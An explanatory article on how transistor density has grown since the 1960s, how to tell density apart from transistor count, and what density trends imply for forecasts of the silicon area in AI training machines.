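# Transistor density trends and forecasts of the size of AI training hardware

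## What transistor density measures and how it bears on hardware size

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of a chip. It has risen several hundred thousand-fold since the early 1970s, which is a large part of why a phone can now do work that once took a roomful of equipment. AI forecasters often extend this trend, arguing that if transistors keep shrinking, the warehouse-sized machines that train today's AI models should shrink too. Whether they are right depends on how fast density is still rising and on what they assume will stay constant.

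A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through the rest, and circuits of many transistors store data and do arithmetic. Manufacturers build billions of transistors on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. "Chip" can mean either a die or the finished package that contains it. A package used to hold one die, but the package of a modern AI chip may hold several side by side.

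Companies sell each generation of manufacturing, or process node, under a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", but these names are no longer physical measurements. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected figures on 4,031 processors released since 2000, but used only chips made by TSMC of Taiwan for their detailed work on transistor size, because manufacturers measure process size differently. To compare nodes physically, engineers can multiply the gate pitch (the spacing between neighbouring gates) by the metal pitch (the spacing between neighbouring wires), which approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. They can also divide a finished chip's transistor count by its area.

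Nvidia's H100, a processor announced in 2022 for AI work, has 80 billion transistors on an 814 mm² die (NVIDIA, 2022), which is 98 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). This figure is an average over arithmetic units, control logic, connections to the outside, and SRAM (fast memory built from transistors on the die), which differ widely in density. Sun and colleagues found little variation in density among graphics processors (GPUs) of the same process size. Density varies much more between different kinds of chip. On TSMC's 7 nm process, AMD's Vega 20 GPU reached about 40 MTr/mm² and Apple's A12 phone chip about 83. A trend line that starts with one kind of chip and ends with another therefore partly reflects the change in the kind of chip.

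### Count is not density

The number of transistors on a chip equals density times area, so the count can rise because transistors shrink or because chips get bigger. Writers often confuse density with count. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) introduces a chart of "transistor density", which it defines as "the number of transistors on integrated circuits", and a few lines later calls the same quantity the transistor count. "Count" is the correct term, since the data page for the series, Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026), gives the unit as "transistors" rather than transistors per unit of area.

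Writers can easily repeat the mistake of treating the number of transistors on a chip as a measure of density. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites Our World in Data's article for a continuing increase in transistor density. Kressel, writing for the OECD, states Moore's law as a doubling of density every two years, but Gordon Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975 were about the number of components on a chip.

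The difference between transistor count and transistor density matters because chips have not stayed the same size. Sun and colleagues found that smaller transistors alone could not keep GPU transistor counts on the Moore's law path, and that growth in the largest dies supplied some of the increase. Packaging several dies together also raises the count. Rupp, who compiled the series that Our World in Data charts, treated AMD's Epyc as the record holder of its day in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. The Epyc had 19 billion transistors, spread across four dies in one package. Our World in Data plots the highest count for each year, which favours whichever company put the most silicon into a single product.

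### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity grows at a constant rate and doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(n/T) over n years. The number of doublings between two observations n years apart is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one, and T is n divided by that number.

Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives a transistor count of 2,308 in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. The text labels these figures averages, but they are maxima under the data page's rule. The count grew by a factor of about 25.2 million, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years. That is a doubling every 2.03 years, or growth of 41% a year and about 30-fold per decade.

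Transistor count grows faster than density when chips also get larger. The 1971 figure fits Intel's 4004, which had a die of 12 mm². The 2021 figure is exactly the published count for AMD's Aldebaran, a two-die processor for supercomputing and AI with a total area somewhere between 1,450 and 1,580 mm². If those are the two chips, area grew at least 120-fold and accounts for about seven of the 24.6 doublings in transistor count. Density doubled fewer than 18 times, or once every 2.8 years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and choosing different ones would change the result. Apple's A15 phone chip, also from 2021, held 15 billion transistors at 139 MTr/mm², which is over three times Aldebaran's density with about a quarter of its count. Still, a forecaster who reads the count chart as a density chart would expect density to grow 30-fold per decade, while these two chips support less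 than 12-fold growth.

Small differences in T compound quickly:

| Doubling period | Growth per year | Factor over 10 years | Factor over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 32 | 1,024 |
| 3 years | 26% | 10 | 102 |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 | 32 |

### From density to silicon area

AI training consists mostly of arithmetic on non-integer numbers, and engineers rate a processor by how many such operations it performs per second (FLOP/s). The rating means little without the number of bits used for each number, since a processor can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Given a required rate, the processor silicon that a machine needs is:

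Silicon area = required operations per second / (transistors per mm² × operations per second per transistor)

NVIDIA's preliminary rating for the H100 was 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 12,500 for each of its 80 billion transistors. (The chip that shipped was about 1% slower.) At that rate, and at the H100's density of 98 million transistors per square millimetre, hardware that performs 10^18 of these operations per second needs roughly 814,000 mm² (0.81 m²) of chip area, the equivalent of a thousand H100 dies.

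The same calculation for the H100's predecessor, the A100, shows that density is only one of the two factors in the denominator. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², or 66 MTr/mm², and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 5,760 per transistor. The target machine would need 2.65 m² of A100 silicon. The area therefore fell by a factor of a little over three in one generation, while density rose by a factor of only 1.5, a figure that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also reports. The remaining factor of 2.2 came from more operations per second per transistor. NVIDIA attributes the speed-up of the whole chip to 22% more processing blocks, twice as much matrix arithmetic per block in each clock cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times faster, which raises output without raising density.

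Operations per transistor are comparable between chips only if the rates use the same number format and treat sparsity the same way. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists 12,000 and 25,000 operations per second per transistor, which match NVIDIA's quoted rates for the A100 and H100 with sparsity. This feature doubles the quoted speed by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in the data, so the figures halve without it. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also doubles the H100's rating. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit rate without sparsity to a new chip's 8-bit rate with sparsity therefore introduces a factor of four that is unrelated to transistors.

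Area halves when density doubles only if the required number of operations per second stays the same and each transistor still performs as many of them as before. For the second condition to hold, the clock must not slow down, whether because of the circuit design or because the denser chip runs too hot. The share of transistors that do arithmetic must also stay the same relative to the share used for memory, control and spares (the H100 as sold uses 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its full die). Finally, the doubling must apply to the whole die. If half of a die is SRAM that does not shrink, doubling the density of the other half cuts the area by only a quarter.

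These conditions can also fail in a favourable direction. Sun and colleagues found that GPU clock speeds had tripled, from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, and ranked this as the biggest contributor to GPU performance. Over that period, area per operation fell faster than it would have from higher density alone.

The estimate must also be corrected for utilisation, because peak ratings assume that every arithmetic unit is always busy. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* puts utilisation in practice at 30–75% at best, and lower as more processors work in parallel and spend time exchanging data. At 40% utilisation, sustaining 10^18 operations per second would take 2 m² of H100 silicon instead of 0.81 m². A machine with fewer, faster chips might achieve higher utilisation and so need less silicon, but density figures can't be used to estimate how much less.

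Processor silicon is a small part of a training machine. Each H100 module also carries five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made from separate memory chips (DRAM) that the formula leaves out. NVIDIA's 2022 design for linking 256 H100s spreads them over 32 servers, with dedicated switch chips inside and between the servers. The 256 processor dies would cover 0.21 m², less than a sheet of A2 paper. The rest of the machine is memory, circuit boards, cables, power supplies and cooling. Halving the area of the processor dies without changing anything else would barely reduce the machine's size.

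### Three forecasts of size

A claim that AI training hardware "will become much smaller" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

A same-compute forecast gives the size of a future machine that performs as many operations per second as a particular present-day machine. The formula applies directly, with the numerator fixed.

A same-capability forecast gives the size of a future machine that can train a model as capable as a given model of today. In this forecast, the number of operations in the numerator also falls, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that gains in hardware and in algorithms multiply. According to Pilz and colleagues, better algorithms halved the operations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition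 test, every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The cost of such a training run fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Fewer operations over the same training time mean less silicon, but the fall in cost doesn't directly measure the reduction in size, because chip prices can also fall for unrelated reasons.

A largest-machine forecast estimates the size of the biggest training machines in use at a future date. That size depends on how much developers decide to build, and they have been building a great deal. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure that the operations used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the number of chips in the leading machine has grown 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, it projects about two million chips by 2030, between 1% and 27% of that year's world production of AI chips. This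 growth does not require smaller transistors. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post, reports a "stark lack of progress" in density but nevertheless argues that bigger systems have plausible economic routes even if miniaturisation runs out.

Suppose a machine today contains 1 m² of processor silicon and, for illustration, that operations per square millimetre double every two years. Four years later, machines built with the same technology could differ greatly in size. One with the same compute as the original would need 0.25 m² of silicon. If algorithms also improve at the image-recognition rate, which may well be wrong for other kinds of model, the operations required would fall by a factor of 40, and a machine with the same capability would need roughly 0.006 m², the area of about eight H100 dies. If the original was the largest machine of its day, and the number of chips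 in the largest machines grows 1.6-fold a year with no change in chip size, its successor would contain 6.6 m².

Pilz and colleagues explain how the shrinking and the growth can happen at the same time. They say cheaper computation and better algorithms have an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", which lets every developer get a better model for the same budget. The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, and they have historically raised their spending faster than the rest.

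## Transistor counts and die areas of chips that were sold

Going by the published transistor counts and die areas of chips sold, transistor density doubled about every 17 months until the early 1970s and has since doubled every two and a half to three years on average. These rates are slower than those in the familiar versions of Moore's law, which describe transistor counts rather than density. The later average covers some periods when density doubled in about two years and others when it took about four.

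### What Moore counted

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) estimated the number of components per circuit that made each component cheapest. Adding components spread the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but it also spoiled more circuits in manufacture. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, doubling roughly every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew this trend line through five data points covering 1959 to 1964.

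Moore counted resistors and diodes as components, along with transistors, and his forecast did not require any of them to shrink. He estimated that existing manufacturing tolerances already allowed one component every two-thousandths of an inch in each direction, or about 390 per square millimetre, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch. Manufacturers mainly had to learn to fill that area with components without producing too many defective circuits.

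Ten years later, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, explained the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Doubling every year for the 16 years since the first planar transistor of 1959 would multiply the component count by about 65,000. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines and spaces had raised density about 32-fold, for a combined factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which included using less of the chip for wiring and for insulation between components. He calculated this last factor by division, so it includes any error in the other two and in the assumption that the count had doubled exactly once a year.

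His figures also allow an estimate of growth in density alone. Finer lines and cleverness together increased density by a factor of 3,200 in 16 years, which is 11.6 doublings, or one every 1.4 years.

Moore's chip for 1975 was a memory device of a kind that needs no electrical contacts inside its array, and he thought tighter packing could add at most another factor of four. Once those gains ran out, he expected the number of components per chip to double about every two years by the end of the decade, partly because chips would get larger. Finer lines alone had doubled density only once every 3.2 years, so applying the two-year rule to density assumes faster shrinkage than Moore had measured.

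Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) argue in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* that cleverness in devices and circuits has been essential to keeping up with Moore's law. Mollick (2006) divides this cleverness into technical cleverness and technical innovation, and lists both with die size and line dimension as the main causes of growth.

### The densest Intel chips, 1959 to 2013

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, measured density directly from the transistor counts and areas of early Fairchild circuits and Intel processors up to 2013. They chose these two companies because their chips together form the longest public series. They kept only the densest product of each year because cheaper products made on old processes would obscure what the factories could do.

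Burg and Ausubel first reproduced Moore's law for transistor counts, which doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months in later years. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years in the same data, so they switched to density. They fitted two exponential phases, with density doubling every 17 months from 1959 and every 33 months from 1973. The 17-month figure agrees well with the 1.4 years implied by Moore's breakdown.

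A steady 33-month doubling fits the later data poorly, however. Every observation since 1999 lies above the line, and the errors of neighbouring years resemble each other, which suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Burg and Ausubel therefore tried a sum of logistic (S-shaped) curves:

density at time t = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

Each curve, or wave, has three parameters: the ceiling K that it approaches, the year τ in which it reaches half that ceiling, and r, which sets how fast it climbs. A wave takes (ln 81)/r years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and Burg and Ausubel call this its characteristic time. The idea is that a new manufacturing technique brings rapid gains, matures and gives way to another. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on computing for genetics, likewise describes long exponential trends in technology as many S-curves added together.

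To find the waves, they used a pattern-recognition algorithm to search the series for three successive points with a growth rate above 0.35 a year (a doubling in under two years), followed by a levelling-off across at least four consecutive years. They took the ceilings from the ends of these intervals and the growth rates from the slopes before them. They also calculated where growth switched from accelerating to decelerating, and used separate peak-detection software as a check. They used these values as starting points for a search program, which adjusted the parameters until the sum of the curves matched the logarithm of density as closely as possible.

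In a two-wave version, the midpoints were about 1979 and 2008, and each wave had a characteristic time of 9.5 years. The values from the six-wave version are below, with the ceilings converted from logarithms.

| Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Ratio to previous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8 |
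| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million | 13 |

(For the last ceiling Burg and Ausubel print a logarithm of 9.95, which lies outside their own interval of 6.9 to 7.0 and must be a misprint. The table uses the middle of the interval.)

They summarise the pattern as a rise of at least tenfold within about six years, followed by at least three years of negligible growth. "At least tenfold" slightly overstates the wave centred on 1980, which raised the ceiling only about eightfold.

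A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. If it takes six years, density doubles every 1.8 years during the rise. Adding three flat years brings the average to 2.7 years per doubling. The average would be 2.9 years if the cycle lasted 9.5 years, but that figure is the characteristic time of the two-wave fit, and the six waves last nine years on average. Most of the steps were also larger than tenfold. Density doubled about 19 times from the first ceiling to the last, and the first and last midpoints are 42 years apart, which gives one doubling every 2.2 years. That average includes the very fast growth before 1973, so 33 months is a better guide to the later period.

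### Whether the six waves are real

Burg and Ausubel compared their models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that is lower (better) for a closer fit and higher for each extra parameter. The model with two steady exponential phases scored −26, the two-wave model −40 and the six-wave model −46. By the usual interpretation, these scores are strong evidence against the exponential model and more modest evidence for six waves over two.

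I would put it differently for the number six, because the score rests on assumptions that the procedure breaks.

A six-wave model fits 18 parameters to at most 55 annual observations. The criterion penalizes those parameters, but not the search that chose the number and positions of the waves. It also usually treats errors in successive years as independent. The densest chip of one year often comes from the same factory process as the densest chip of the year before, so 55 observations contain less information than 55 independent ones would.

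The flat years are also partly a product of the method. The algorithm accepted a rise as a wave only if growth then levelled off for several years, so every wave it found had to end in a plateau. Burg and Ausubel argue that estimating the midpoints and characteristic times directly from the data limits overfitting, but this doesn't help much when the fit is then judged against the same data. They don't report a better test, which would be to generate artificial series with steady growth and irregular product launches, run the same algorithm on them, and count how often six waves appear.

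Published figures for individual Intel chips support only some of the plateaus. The 80286 of 1982 had 2,730 transistors per square millimetre and the 80386 of 1985 had 2,640, so growth did stop for a while after the wave centred on 1980. A pause after the wave centred on 1999 is harder to find, since Intel reached 556,000 per square millimetre in 2001, 928,000 in 2003 and 1.66 million in 2004.

Data from after 2013 provide a small test of the wave model. The last wave should have levelled off near 9 million transistors per square millimetre. Intel's Ivy Bridge desktop chip had 8.75 million in 2012, and its Skylake chip had 14.3 million in 2015, about 60% above that level. Burg and Ausubel could call this the start of a seventh wave, since they say the next one is due, but their model is very hard to refute if it can add a wave whenever density rises.

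They also match waves to inventions loosely. They link the fifth wave to the 80486, a product rather than a manufacturing technique, and say that deep-ultraviolet lithography "perhaps" explains the sixth. They then fit another S-curve through the six midpoints and project one or two more waves before density saturates. They call this a speculative leap, which is fair because the curve is fitted to only six points, all of them estimates.

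Density grew unevenly, so a single exponential describes it poorly. The evidence is too weak to show that there were six waves, or that they follow a nine-year cycle that forecasters could use to predict when the next rise will begin.

### Processors from 1971 to 2026

The table lists Intel processors for personal computers up to 2015 and Apple phone chips from 2013. Each doubling period is calculated from a chip and the previous one from the same company, so that the switch from desktop to phone chips doesn't distort it. For 2026, the table uses Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor.

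| Year | Processor | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Density (MTr/mm²) | Doubling period since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,250 | 12 | 0.00019 | – |
| 1989 | Intel 80486 | 1.18 million | 173 | 0.0068 | 3.5 years |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 217 | 0.19 | 2.3 years |
| 2012 | Intel Core i7 (Ivy Bridge) | 1.4 billion | 160 | 8.75 | 2.2 years |
| 2015 | Intel Core i7 (Skylake) | 1.75 billion | 122 | 14.3 | 4.2 years |
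| 2013 | Apple A7 | 1 billion | 102 | 9.8 | – (new series) |
| 2019 | Apple A13 | 8.5 billion | 98 | 86 | 1.9 years |
| 2023 | Apple A17 | 19 billion | 104 | 183 | 3.7 years |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | no public figure | unknown | unknown |

Over the whole Intel series, density doubled every 2.7 years, almost exactly the 33 months (2.75 years) that Burg and Ausubel found. From the 4004 to the A17, it doubled every 2.6 years, a period shortened slightly by the switch to phone chips.

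Transistor density doubled every 2.2 years between 1989 and 2012, faster than between 1971 and 1989, so the doubling period did not lengthen steadily. A forecaster in 2012 would have found slower growth over the previous four decades than over the previous two, when the trend was close to the popular two-year rule.

### Slower growth since 2010

Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, says transistor density now takes more than three years to double, but shows no calculation for this figure. Zhang contrasts it with doubling times of one year in Moore's 1965 paper and two years in his 1975 paper. Those earlier figures were for counts per chip, so part of the apparent slowdown comes from comparing density with counts.

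He also proposes a replacement for Moore's law in which growth gradually slows. The logarithm of density follows a·x/ln x + b, where x is the number of years since 1943. The slope is proportional to 1/ln x − 1/(ln x)², which falls by only 14% between 1975 and 2022. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.3 years in 2022, while Zhang's own figure is more than three. He "cautiously" bets that the formula will last for 20 years, and it implies hardly any further slowing over that period. The formula may fit the long record reasonably well, but it can't represent a sharp slowdown after 2010.

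Industry figures show that growth in transistor counts has slowed sharply for some products. Design & Reuse's *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (2020), which reproduces findings of the market research firm IC Insights, reports that counts in Intel's PC processors grew about 40% a year until 2010 and about 20% a year afterwards, which lengthened the doubling period from 2.1 years to 3.8. Counts in server processors paused in the mid-to-late 2000s and then grew about 25% a year. Growth in DRAM counts slowed from 45% a year to about 20%.

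For Intel's PC processors, though, growth in transistor counts slowed more than growth in density. Intel's four-core Sandy Bridge chip of 2011 had 1.16 billion transistors on 216 mm², and the four-core Skylake of 2015 had 1.75 billion on 122 mm². The count rose only 11% a year, but density rose 28% a year, doubling every 2.8 years. Intel used much of the improvement in density to make the chip smaller. The starting year matters here too, since starting with Ivy Bridge, one year later, gives the doubling time of 4.2 years in the table.

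Density growth in Apple's phone chips slowed later. IC Insights found that their transistor counts grew 43% a year from the A7 in 2013 to the A13 in 2019. The two chips had almost the same area, so nearly all of that growth came from density. From the A13 to the A17, density took 3.7 years to double, and most of the gain came in the first year, when the A14 reached 134 MTr/mm². From the A14 to the A17, the implied doubling period is 6.7 years. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, a 2025 phone chip, doesn't suggest a recovery. Its reported density is 160 MTr/mm², while its reported count and area give 190, and both are fairly close to the A17's 183.

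### The contribution of larger dies

IC Insights nevertheless concluded that Moore's law still held for the industry as a whole, and Sun and colleagues concluded much the same from processors released between 2000 and 2019. Both judged by transistor counts, which flash memory makers, for example, raise by stacking cells in layers. IC Insights' figures include a flash chip with 96 layers.

Sun and colleagues don't calculate how much of the growth in GPU transistor counts came from larger dies, but two Nvidia chips give an idea. The NV10 of 1999 had 17 million transistors on 111 mm², and the GT200 of 2008 had 1.4 billion on 576 mm². Between the two chips, transistor count doubled every 1.4 years and density every 2.3 years. Larger die area accounted for 37% of the doublings in transistor count.

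Manufacturers can't keep making a single die larger. Sun and colleagues note that larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so fewer pass testing and each good one costs more. They expected graphics processors to follow CPUs in combining several dies in one package. Rubin combines two dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print at once with two smaller dies for input and output.

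Sun and colleagues count such a package as one chip because a programmer can use it as one. This rule is sensible for studying performance. But they lacked Intel's figures for the years after 2014, and AMD's large high-end processors helped keep the CPU trend on its earlier path. Their finding that CPU transistor counts kept growing exponentially is therefore weak evidence that transistors kept shrinking at the old rate.

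### How the choice of chips affects the rate

A forecaster who divides count by area still has to decide which chips to include. Choosing the chip with the highest count each year, as Our World in Data does, favors large chips. The startup Cerebras built a processor out of almost a whole wafer, and its 1.2 trillion transistors would set a record by a wide margin on a chart of counts. But its density was close to that of the largest GPU. Burg and Ausubel give its area as 56 times the GPU's, which makes about 21 billion transistors per GPU-sized area, roughly what the GPU itself contained.

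Selecting the densest chip each year favours phone chips, whose density may be a poor guide to that of large processors. In 2017, Huawei's Kirin 970 phone chip had 57 million transistors per mm², compared with 25 million for AMD's Epyc server processor.

Cache also affects density. It is made of SRAM, whose small identical cells sit in tight rows, so it usually has more transistors per square millimetre than the logic around it. Intel sold a version of its Pentium 4 in 2004 with 112 million transistors on 110 mm², and another in 2005 with a larger cache and 169 million transistors on 143 mm². The larger cache raised the density of the whole chip by 16%, even though both versions used the same 90 nm process.

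The share of transistors used for cache has varied widely. Cache took up 90% of the transistors in DEC's last Alpha processor, whereas Design & Reuse describes GPUs as having no significant amount of it. These differences may also have influenced the later waves in Burg and Ausubel's series, which covers both desktop and laptop processors. Intel's Pentium M laptop chip of 2003 was 2.4 times as dense as its Pentium 4 desktop chip of 2002, which was made on the same 130 nm process, partly because of cache.

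The most serious gap in the record exists because companies have stopped publishing transistor counts and die areas. Burg and Ausubel say that Intel stopped reporting them in 2014, while IC Insights dates the end of detailed counts to 2017. Either way, the gap covers years in which Intel struggled to bring its 10 nm process into production. Its 2021 desktop chip, Rocket Lake, was still made on a 14 nm process. An unofficial figure for that chip's density is at least 22 MTr/mm², only about 1.5 times the density of Skylake six years earlier. Intel was selling denser laptop chips by then, but without public counts nobody outside the company can place them accurately on the trend. Analysts who continue the series with Apple or AMD chips are replacing Intel, which had fallen behind, with companies whose supplier, TSMC, was advancing.

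Apple has announced transistor counts for its newer M3 and M4 computer processors, and Nvidia has for Rubin and its companion processor Vera, but there are no reliable public figures for their die areas. Transistor counts therefore run to 2026, but there are very few comparable density figures after 2023.

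## Dimensions of manufacturing processes and memory cells

Engineers can estimate a chip's transistor density from the spacing of gates and wires in its manufacturing process, even when the chipmaker publishes no transistor count or die area. According to TSMC, the density of its logic circuits has doubled about every five years since 2020, while its SRAM density has grown by only about 20% in total. Manufacturers usually quote density for logic alone, so their figures overstate how much a whole chip shrinks.

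### How node names lost their meaning

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, a node name gave the length of the transistor's gate until around 2000, when simply shrinking transistors became difficult. Engineers found other ways to raise density, and manufacturers kept lowering the number in the name. By the time they reached "7 nm", the gate was 15 nm long. In TSMC's 7 nm process (N7), the gates are 57 nm apart and the closest wires are 40 nm apart, according to *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, an article in the semiconductor newsletter Angstronomics.

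The number in each new process name is about 0.7 times the previous one, as in 10, 7 and 5. Shrinking a square's sides by that factor halves its area, so the names seem to imply that density doubles at each step. If "7 nm" and "2 nm" were real dimensions, density would have risen by a factor of (7/2)², or about 12, between them. The density gains TSMC claims for the steps from N7 to its 2 nm process (N2) multiply to only 3.5.

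In *Moore's Law, past and future*, on Soft Machines, Richard Jones dates the break to 2012, when the finFET arrived. In a finFET, current flows through a thin fin that stands up from the silicon, with the gate on its sides. The two dates are compatible because the names kept tracking the spacing of transistors after they stopped matching the gate length. From the 350 nm node of 1994 to the 90 nm node of 2002, the names imply a 15-fold rise in density. Jones's measure of spacing, which doubled every 2.2 years over that period, implies a 12-fold rise.

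Process names also differ between companies. Intel renamed its improved 10 nm process "Intel 7", and EEJournal notes that Intel had already described it as roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm process.

Researchers need a conversion factor to compare chips from different nodes, but the available ones differ widely. Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, fitted curves to Intel's published data and estimated that the area of a circuit fell 755-fold between 130 nm and 7 nm. Squaring the ratio of the node names gives 345-fold, and an earlier method based on simulations and an industry roadmap gives 110-fold. For the step from 10 nm to 7 nm, Sarangi and Baas's curve predicts a 37% cut in area, which is closer to TSMC's figure of 30–35% than the earlier method's 59%.

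Their 755-fold figure relies on an extrapolated value for 7 nm, because Intel's data ended at 10 nm. The total is also high because Intel's last two steps, to 14 nm and to 10 nm, each cut logic area to 0.37 of its previous value, a 2.7-fold gain in density. However, Intel's generations were getting longer, and if a 2.7-fold gain takes six years, density doubles only every 4.2 years.

### The minimum footprint of a transistor

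On N7, a transistor's minimum footprint (gate pitch times metal pitch) is 57 × 40 = 2,280 nm², which would allow 439 million transistors per square millimetre. N7 logic reaches only about 91 million, because a real circuit also needs room for several wires beside each transistor and for gaps between groups of transistors. The footprint is therefore a lower limit on area, and is mainly useful for comparing one process with the next.

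Jones plotted this footprint for each node since 1994. Through the first five nodes, up to 2002, it shrank fast enough to double density every 2.2 years. The shrinking slowed slightly over the last three generations of flat transistors, which ended in 2009. FinFETs then extended the trend for roughly another decade, before it levelled off markedly at "2 nm". At that node, TSMC replaced fins with stacked horizontal channels that the gate surrounds completely.

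The data for the levelling are weaker than those for the early trend. Jones took his figures up to 2014 from a Stanford laboratory, but his figures from 2017 onwards come from successive editions of an industry roadmap, which mixes existing processes with planned ones.

Engineers also save space in some ways that the footprint doesn't capture. They build logic in rows, and the height of a row depends on more than the metal pitch. Between N7 and TSMC's 5 nm process (N5), the metal pitch fell from 40 to 28 nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 51 nm, which shrank the footprint by a factor of 1.6. But the height of a row fell only from 240 to 210 nm. Angstronomics attributes this partly to N5's unusual way of separating neighbouring circuits, which needs extra contacts under the power lines. Intel, by contrast, narrowed the gaps within each row on its "Intel 4" process, whose logic is 33% denser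 than comparable N5 logic despite a wider metal pitch.

Such savings may become more important. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* quotes a roadmap's explanation that moving the power wiring to the back of a chip shrinks circuits without reducing any critical dimension. Charted footprints could therefore stop shrinking while density continued to rise slowly.

### Density from standard cells

Chip designers assemble logic from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits of equal height that fit together in rows. Mark Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, urged every chipmaker to publish a density based on two of these cells. Bohr, an Intel engineer, chose a very small cell and a very large one:

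Logic density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND cell / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

A two-input NAND cell has four transistors and outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A scan flip-flop stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing the chip. The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs.

Angstronomics calculates both areas from the height of a row and the gate pitch. A NAND cell is three gate pitches wide on recent processes, and a flip-flop with 32 transistors is 19 wide. On N7, each cell is one gate pitch wider, because two inactive "dummy" gates instead of one separate it from its neighbour.

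| | N7 | N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a row | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| Width of a NAND cell | 4 gate pitches | 3 gate pitches |
| Density of a NAND cell | 73 MTr/mm² | 124 MTr/mm² |
| Width of a scan flip-flop | 20 gate pitches | 19 gate pitches |
| Density of a scan flip-flop | 117 MTr/mm² | 157 MTr/mm² |
| Weighted logic density | 90.6 MTr/mm² | 137.6 MTr/mm² |

The weighted density rose by a factor of 1.52. Smaller dimensions account for a factor of 1.28, and the removal of a dummy gate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.19. SemiWiki reports a gain of about 20% from the same change on Intel's 10 nm process, and notes that gate pitch doesn't reflect this gain.

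The formula also allows comparisons between companies. Intel listed 100.8 MTr/mm² for the densest cells of its 10 nm process, which is more than TSMC achieved at "7 nm". The new name "Intel 7" therefore brought Intel's label closer to its rivals'. Samsung's "4 nm" process has a calculated density of 136.5 MTr/mm², slightly below that of TSMC's "5 nm" process.

Transistor density also varies within a single process, depending on which cell library the designer uses. The table gives figures for the densest cells, in which each transistor has two fins. Cells with three fins carry more current and run faster, but they take up more room. On N5, they reach only 92.3 MTr/mm², a third less than the two-fin cells. A processor designed for speed can therefore have a much lower density than the table lists for its process.

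### TSMC's stated gains

In its 2019 conference paper on N5, TSMC claimed that the process had about 1.84 times the logic density of N7. According to Angstronomics, the paper gave no transistor dimensions, so analysts multiplied N7's density by TSMC's factor to get about 171 MTr/mm². Angstronomics later measured N5 transistors on electron-microscope images that System Plus Consulting had taken of Apple's A15 phone chip. Those measurements gave the much lower density in the table, 137.6 MTr/mm².

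The two results differ because TSMC compared the areas of the same processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72, laid out on both processes, instead of using Bohr's formula. Designers can make this core smaller by accepting a lower clock speed, so its area on each process depends on the speed, and TSMC can choose which speeds to compare. Angstronomics concedes that a complete core is in some ways the more realistic test, but points out that the average density of finished N5 chips agrees with the formula and that none of them reached 171.

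The table gives TSMC's claims for N7 and later processes. "Whole chip" refers to a mixture of logic, SRAM and analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals.

| Process | Compared with | Stated gain in density | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | 3 times, logic | 2018 |
| N5 | N7 | about 1.84 times, logic | 2020 |
| N3E | N5 | about 1.6 times, logic | 2023 |
| N3P | N3E | 1.04 times, whole chip | 2024 |
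| N2 and N2P | N3E | 1.2 times, logic; 1.15 times, whole chip | 2025 (N2) |
| A16 | N2P | up to 1.10 times, whole chip | 2026 (planned) |
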